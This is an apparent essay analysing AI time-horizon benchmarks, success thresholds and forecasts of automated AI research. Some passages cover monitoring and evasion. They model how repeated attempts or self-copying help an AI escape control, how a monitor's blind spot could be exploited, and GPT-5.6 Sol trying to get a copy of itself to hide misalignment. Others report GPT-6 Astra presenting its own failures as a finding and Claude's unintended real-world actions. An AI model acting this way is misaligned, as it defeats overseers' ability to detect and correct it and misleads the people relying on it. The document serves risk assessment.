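β_work and β_benchmark are the slopes of the two success curves. If the slopes are equal, the ratio is the same at every threshold. If success falls more gradually in real work, the ratio grows with the threshold.

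OpenAI's two success rates for October give a rough estimate of the slope in real work. If the two groups are centered at 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, the slope is 0.66, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, which is reasonably close to Naam's 12 minutes. With a benchmark slope of 0.86, the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-work horizon is 1.6 times as large at 80% as at 50%, and would be five times as large at 99%.

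An 80% benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of 33 hours if the gap between thresholds is fivefold, or 66 hours if it is tenfold. Dividing these by OpenAI's real-work horizon of a little over two hours gives a benchmark-to-real-work ratio of roughly 13 to 30 at 50%, compared with Naam's 33 at 80%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% may therefore more than double the ratio or hardly change it.

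Comparing success rates at a given task length is more direct, because it doesn't require estimating OpenAI's 80% horizon from success rates below 50%.

| Time a person would need | Success implied by benchmarks | OpenAI's October estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 87–89% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 81–82% | 35% |

These figures describe the same gap as the ratio of 33, but they show its practical size more clearly. An agent expected to fail about one task in nine actually fails more than half.

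Using a measured METR horizon instead of the capabilities index gives a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours implies a success rate of roughly 70% to 78% on tasks of two to four hours, depending on the slope. OpenAI's agents achieved 23% in March. Those agents ran on models from a different company than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, but even the bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies a success rate of about 60%.

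### Is the gap widening?

The claim that real-work horizons are growing slowly depends on the 80% threshold much more than the claim that they are short does. The next table shows two fits of METR's formula to OpenAI's figures for March and October. The first lets the slope change between the two months, and the second fixes it at 0.86.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, slope can change | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
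| 80% horizon, slope can change | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, slope fixed | 39 min | 2 h 33 min | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, slope fixed | 8 min | 30 min | 3.6 months |

With a changing slope, the 80% horizon barely grew in seven months, much as Naam found for June to October. With a fixed slope, it almost quadrupled, doubling as fast as METR's benchmark horizons. The fixed slope still fits all four of OpenAI's success rates to within two percentage points, and errors of that size are plausible when an AI judges the outcomes.

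OpenAI's figures for these two groups of tasks therefore don't establish whether the 80% horizon is growing slowly. Errors in the estimated task lengths add to the uncertainty, as they do for METR's own 80% horizons. The figures are clearer evidence that the 50% horizon grew quickly, with a doubling time between 3.6 and 5 months.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three criticisms in an addendum: the capabilities index may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

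The index is a real weakness. Converting a score into a METR horizon assumes that a relationship found in weaker models holds for stronger ones, and a small error in the score can become a large error in hours. But for conversion error alone to explain a ratio of 33, the matched 80% horizon would have to be 12 minutes instead of 6.6 hours, a difference of five doublings. Twelve minutes is shorter than the horizon METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

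Anthropic's lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best models anywhere, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. Anthropic might still have a smaller gap between benchmarks and real work than its competitors. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and uses little or no Anthropic data for that reason.

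Impossible tasks can greatly distort an 80% horizon. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to implement an idea that can't work. This table shows how much such requests would shorten measured horizons, assuming a slope of 0.86 on the possible tasks.

| Share of impossible tasks | Fall in 50% horizon | Fall in 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 28% |
| 10% | 23% | 55% |
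| 19% | 43% | 97% |
| 20% | 45% | no horizon exists |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at nearly 99% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon becomes 33 times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore account for Naam's entire ratio for OpenAI, even if the agent were just as capable in real work as on benchmarks.

Bad requests are much less able to explain the success rates themselves. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent expected to succeed at 89% of two-to-four-hour tasks would still succeed at 72%, well above the 46% that OpenAI found. Nearly half of those tasks would have to be impossible to bring success down to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share would have to be well over half. Bad requests probably explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

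### Choosing what to delegate

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, whereas METR gives every model the same suite. If researchers mostly delegate work they expect an agent to finish, the measured success rate is higher than it would be across all their work. The gap between benchmarks and real work would then be wider than it appears in Naam's figures.

Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and a tenth of the tasks it receives are difficult. Its overall success rate is 74%. A better agent succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of difficult ones, so researchers trust it more and assign it difficult tasks half the time. Its overall success rate is 65%, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

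Success rates on real work can also rise without any improvement in the agent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's results could have improved because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. For example, at the success rates for monitoring (79%) and for code that runs finished models (25%), an agent that does only those two kinds of work would go from 36% to 52% overall if monitoring grew from a fifth of its tasks to half.

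OpenAI's September report has evidence of both effects. Researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. Agents were also doing much more monitoring and technical help, and monitoring was among the tasks they did best. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of these effects, because a three-hour task can be routine or difficult. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how much more capable they became.

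A fixed set of harder tasks avoids this problem. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of equal length, which supports Naam's view that task length leaves out much of what makes work hard. Their results on the costlier tasks are also closer to OpenAI's internal figures. But doubling times are similar for both groups, which counts against the idea that AI is improving much more slowly on the costlier tasks.

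If real-work and benchmark horizons do grow equally fast, AI would reach a given horizon in work like OpenAI's some months after reaching it on benchmarks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 13 months for a ratio of 13 and about 18 months for a ratio of 33. That is a substantial correction to forecasts based on METR's graph, but far smaller than a 33-fold difference suggests.

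### What counts as success

A success rate also depends on how good the result has to be. Epoch AI tested this by giving models work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against the standard it expects of employees, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

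*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Such a result still counts as a failure, because Epoch would reject it or send it back if an employee submitted it. The requirements that models miss also tend to be the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

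In Epoch AI's November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, newer models raised the average score, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. With partial credit, Fable 5.2 would seem close to replacing Epoch's staff, but its success rate is zero if it must meet every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it meets all ten 14% of the time.

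A zero at the employee standard may understate what AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has learned to do. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began making an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will always make AI look some way from replacing people. The November report found that two Claude models could analyse a data centre as well as a contractor, so even a modest change in the human standard can turn a failure into a success.

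METR found the same problem in software. In its 2025 research update *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. Choosing between a 50% and an 80% threshold could not reveal this difference between automatic grading and full review. The model is now nearly two years old, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about current models.

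Some tasks have no automatic test. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks without such a check.

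OpenAI's internal measure is probably between automatic tests and Epoch's standard in strictness. Its classifier checks for evidence that an agent did what the researcher asked, which is less demanding than requiring work as good as an employee's. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers still criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to the Rundown AI.

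### Replacing people and saving time

Transformer observes that people often share METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. OpenAI's data make that hard to conclude from a 50% horizon. In October, agents at the company failed or needed help with most tasks that would take a person half a day, even though the work was computer-based and the company had expert users and some of the best models.

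The agents were still clearly valuable. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people who have organised their work around agents may find it hard to imagine working without them. But their answers fit how much researchers use agents. Median use per researcher was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

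Both findings make sense if researchers can catch failures cheaply. In the earlier $100 example, an AI was worth using above 25% success when a check caught every failure, and above 84% when it caught only 80% of them. For both groups of longer tasks, OpenAI's success rates were below 25% in March and above it in October. Even the rate for monitoring, 79%, is below 84%. The costs at OpenAI are surely different, but the example shows how agents could become useful to experts within a few months and still be far from ready to work unchecked.

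A success rate on delegated tasks also leaves out the work that researchers keep. High-level planning made up a tiny share of agents' output at OpenAI as of August. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half unaided, agents would be doing 23% of the total. If researchers then delegated more of the work they had been keeping, the success rate might fall while agents' share of the total rose.

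Anthropic's measure comes closer to that share. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they would take people. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. Neither company's figure measures how many fewer people the company would need.

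What employers do once AI meets their own standard may be the most informative evidence about economic substitution. Epoch automated part of its chart-making when a model could produce an acceptable chart most of the time, well before anyone could have shown a 99% success rate. Someone can judge a chart at a glance. But Epoch has kept people in charge of planning experiments, where GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that could have passed for a discovery.

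## Which threshold matters for autonomy risk and for forecasts of automated AI research?

The success rate at which an AI becomes dangerous depends on what happens when it fails. An AI that can keep trying unnoticed may be dangerous at a 5% success rate, while one that would be stopped after a single visible mistake has to succeed almost every time. In forecasts of automated AI research, replacing a 50% threshold with an 80% one typically moves the predicted date by about a year, and several other disputed assumptions have a larger effect.

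### Repeated attempts and single chances

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of getting into a computer system on each attempt, and failed attempts have no consequences for it. Over 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting in at least once.

Repetition helps much less if attempts on the same system keep failing for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of systems have a weakness that the AI exploits on half its attempts, and it never gets into the others. Its average success rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a single system succeeds is only about 10%. If any system will do, the AI can try 50 different ones instead, which brings the chance back to 92%.

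If the first mistake ends the attempt, even a high success rate per step may not be enough. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. To have a 90% chance, it needs a 99.9% success rate per step.

Most real cases fall in between, because people notice some failures and miss others. Let s be the chance of success per attempt and q the share of failures that people notice, and assume that they stop the AI the first time they notice one. If attempts are independent and the AI can otherwise continue indefinitely:

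chance of succeeding before anyone stops it = s / (s + q(1 − s))

| Success per attempt | People notice 1% of failures | People notice 10% | People notice all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

Noticing 10% of failures instead of 1% helps a lot against an AI that succeeds 5% of the time, but barely helps against one that succeeds 80% of the time. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only where someone is monitoring the AI for failed attempts.

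### The three threats METR assessed

METR assessed GPT-5 for three threats: faster AI research, AI systems sustaining themselves outside human control, and sabotage inside an AI lab. In a late-2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered the first two again. It used the 50% horizon to project progress and the 80% horizon to judge reliability.

The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected this forward using many resampled versions of its data, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days before release. It deliberately took a high estimate, the 97.5th percentile, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophe through either threat. It expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter than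 the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

METR's estimates for two Anthropic models reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and 16 hours in May. Those models came from a different developer and METR measured them on a different suite, but the estimates suggest that a 20-hour bound was not very cautious for the industry.

An AI that can keep trying can sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, the horizon at 5% success is about 31 times the 50% horizon, or roughly 83 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR gave this model and an earlier version two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, and they failed all ten attempts. But even if the attempts were independent, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. METR also calculated a horizon of about 10 hours for an imaginary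 agent that matches the best AI on each task. That is nearly four times the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though METR warns that choosing the best results afterwards makes this estimate too high.

**Faster AI research.** METR's concern was an AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. It argued that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering, because carefully reviewing an AI's code probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it. A simple formula shows what this implies for success rates. If p is the AI's success rate, v is the time a person spends reviewing each task as a share of the time needed to do it, and the person redoes every failed task:

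speed-up = 1 / (v + 1 − p)

| Success rate | No review | Review takes 5% | Review takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 | 9.1 |

On this reasoning, neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon is strict enough to identify an AI that could speed up engineering tenfold.

But the formula counts only work that people would have done anyway. Research also involves searching for ideas, where a low success rate can be enough. If 5% of an AI's proposed changes to a training method work, and a small experiment shows which ones, the lab can discard the rest. The failed proposals mainly use up computing power for the experiments. A lab might therefore get a lot of value from an AI that is too unreliable to maintain its training systems.

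Acceleration can also become dangerous well before it reaches tenfold. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

To sustain itself outside human control, an AI would have to acquire computing resources, keep them, and avoid shutdown. METR expects this to require high reliability at complex operations, because law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would be working against it. That seems right for keeping resources, because the risk of discovery lasts as long as the AI holds them. An AI with a 99% chance of surviving each week has a 59% chance of surviving a year.

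Acquiring resources leaves more room for failure, since an AI that one cloud provider turns away can try another. Reliability would matter even less if the AI could copy itself. The number of copies grows if each copy sets up, on average, more than one lasting replacement before someone shuts it down, even if most copying attempts fail. The low reliability of individual agents is therefore less reassuring if the first failures don't lead people to act against the other agents.

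An AI that a lab uses every day has thousands of opportunities to sabotage its work, but the lab might withdraw it after catching it once. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out general sabotage because METR had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover. METR did consider whether the model might have tampered with the evaluation itself. It judged sophisticated tampering unlikely, partly because the model's 80% time horizon was probably no more than two hours.

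Monitoring makes the required success rate much higher. METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming. If its misses were independent, a model that reasoned this way in three runs would have less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed in all of them. But if the monitor always misses one kind of reasoning, a model that uses it could go unnoticed every time.

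Clumsy misbehaviour is also a useful warning. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, METR describes incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of observed incidents could therefore mean either that models are safer or that they hide misbehaviour more reliably.

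### Accidents from unreliable systems

Low reliability makes deliberate harm less likely to succeed but accidents more likely. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These were unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. In response, the company cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

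Both mistakes required only access to a real website, not a long time horizon. The number of accidents depends on how many consequential actions an AI takes and how often it gets them wrong. If a company's agents take a million such actions a day and get 99.999% of them right, they still cause ten accidents a day. A more dependable agent can cause more accidents in total. If its failure rate halves but the company lets it take ten times as many actions, accidents rise fivefold.

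A 50% or 80% horizon provides almost no information about this risk. Failure rates on actions that are hard to undo would be more informative, and as with driverless cars, they would have to be far below 1%.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic's main threshold for accelerated AI research is based on the pace of AI progress, not on a success rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not just from more computing power or other inputs.

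METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It couldn't base that judgement on a time horizon, because the model's 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

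A threshold based on acceleration measures the feared effect directly, so nobody has to work out what an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks implies for the speed of research. But the effect may be visible only after it has begun, and outsiders need the company's internal data to check it. A benchmark can provide a warning before a company puts a model to work. Anthropic's wording partly deals with the delay by including acceleration that the company expects, though this makes the threshold depend on Anthropic's own forecasts.

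### Why the AI 2027 forecasters use 80%

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has based its forecasts of automated coding largely on METR's 80% horizons. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This definition calls for a strict threshold, since no company would dismiss its engineers for an AI that fails half of its projects. Even 80% seems low for that, but it is the highest threshold METR publishes, and the forecasters compensate by requiring a very long horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Requiring a long 80% horizon also means requiring very high reliability on shorter work.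 On METR's curve, an AI with a one-year 80% horizon would succeed at about 98% or 99% of week-long tasks, depending on the slope.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

### The dispute over GPT-5

When METR published its results for GPT-5 in August 2025, tdko argued that the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*. A curve in one of the project's graphs reached four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times as long, and tdko doubted that any model released that year would reach that level.

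One of the forecasters agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. The forecaster explained that the curve was a simplified version of the original model and apologised for this, but accepted that people could reasonably judge the forecast by it. The forecaster also said that GPT-5 was not strong evidence against the original model's path to a superhuman coder in 2027. Fixing an error in that model improved its fit to past data but made its prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse.

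A commenter also pointed out that the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. An interval that wide makes GPT-5 a weak test of any particular curve, although even the top of the interval was far below four hours.

tdko turned out to be right about the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, roughly a fifth of what the curve predicted. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 53 minutes. Someone who overlooked the threshold would have concluded that the forecast had come true.

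Measurements of 50% horizons also led to the same broad conclusion, that progress in 2025 was slower than the fastest scenarios required. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), very fast progress would have meant a 50% horizon of about eight hours by August 2025. The post found that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

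Some forecasters have since argued that the 80% score increasingly depends on niche tasks that have little bearing on automating software engineering or AI research. This is plausible, because once an AI can do most tasks of a given length, the few it still fails determine whether it reaches 80%. If those tasks are irrelevant to research, the 80% horizon makes a research AI look further away than it is. But the objection is weaker for the Automated Coder, because a company that dismissed all its engineers would need AI to handle the unusual parts of their work too.

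### How far the threshold moves a forecast

A simple projection shows how much the threshold matters. It starts in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The target is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The first doubling takes 4 months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April.

| Change made to the projection | Time to reach the target | Difference |
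|---|---|---|
| None: one-year horizon at 80% | 43 months | – |
| Use the 50% horizon | 30 months | 13 months sooner |
| Require three years at 80% | 49 months | 6 months later |
| Doubling time of 5.5 months | 59 months | 16 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 27 months | 16 months sooner |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 71 months | 28 months later |

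Switching thresholds matters more here than Kokotajlo's change from three years to one, but less than his revision of the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The tenfold gap for Opus 4.6 probably exaggerates the effect of switching thresholds. With a fivefold gap, the effect would be about 9 months.

The threshold also matters less in forecasts where progress speeds up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 50% horizon reaches one year about 5 months before the 80% horizon does. If each doubling takes 10% more time, the gap is about 30 months.

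The AI Futures model has a parameter that sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. According to METR, changing this parameter alone moves the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to settle its value. This 22-year range is about twenty times the effect of switching between the 50% and 80% success thresholds.

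Changes in the project's published dates also had little to do with the success threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, faster growth in horizons, METR's enlarged suite and Kokotajlo's lower requirement had moved the dates earlier, towards the original forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

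### Forecasts without a success threshold

In August 2026, the forecasters added two methods that don't use time horizons. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift because they were less uncertain about what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

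This replaces uncertainty about the right threshold with uncertainty about the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April estimated an average uplift of 4. Starting from 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward by 8 months, and starting from 1.04 delays it by almost two years. Whether people can estimate their own uplift well enough for this method is at least as uncertain as whether 80% is the right threshold.

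Even so, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. Assuming companies go as fast as they can, the overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range was June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The forecasters next revised their forecast because of evidence of acceleration inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised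 if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

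The choice of scale affects this estimate, but no single success threshold does. If Anthropic's index uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch's, Lewis's objection to that curve also applies to the claim that progress has doubled in speed. The focus on well-specified tasks also means the estimate doesn't establish how much faster models are improving at the messier work where benchmarks and real results diverge.

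Readers can't check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, argues that researchers must be moving much more than twice as fast. The calculation goes as follows:

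1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments hasn't changed, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
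3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace may now take a speed-up of about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with METR's earlier argument that a tenfold speed-up needs nearly full automation, since Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August. Removing that 26% and leaving the rest unchanged would make people at most 1.35 times as fast. Either the staff's estimates are too high, or most of the gain comes from AI helping with work that people still lead and doing work they would otherwise have skipped. In the second case, a success rate on delegated tasks would miss much of the acceleration.

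Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

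On the same day, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts much earlier. They took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this milestone soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

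Their methods still disagree by more than a year. The AI Futures model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. A straight-line projection of research skill gives July or September 2027, and a projection of staff-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028.

These dates are only as reliable as the estimate for Anthropic. If the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models is more accurate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Some people had expected roughly that much this year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3.
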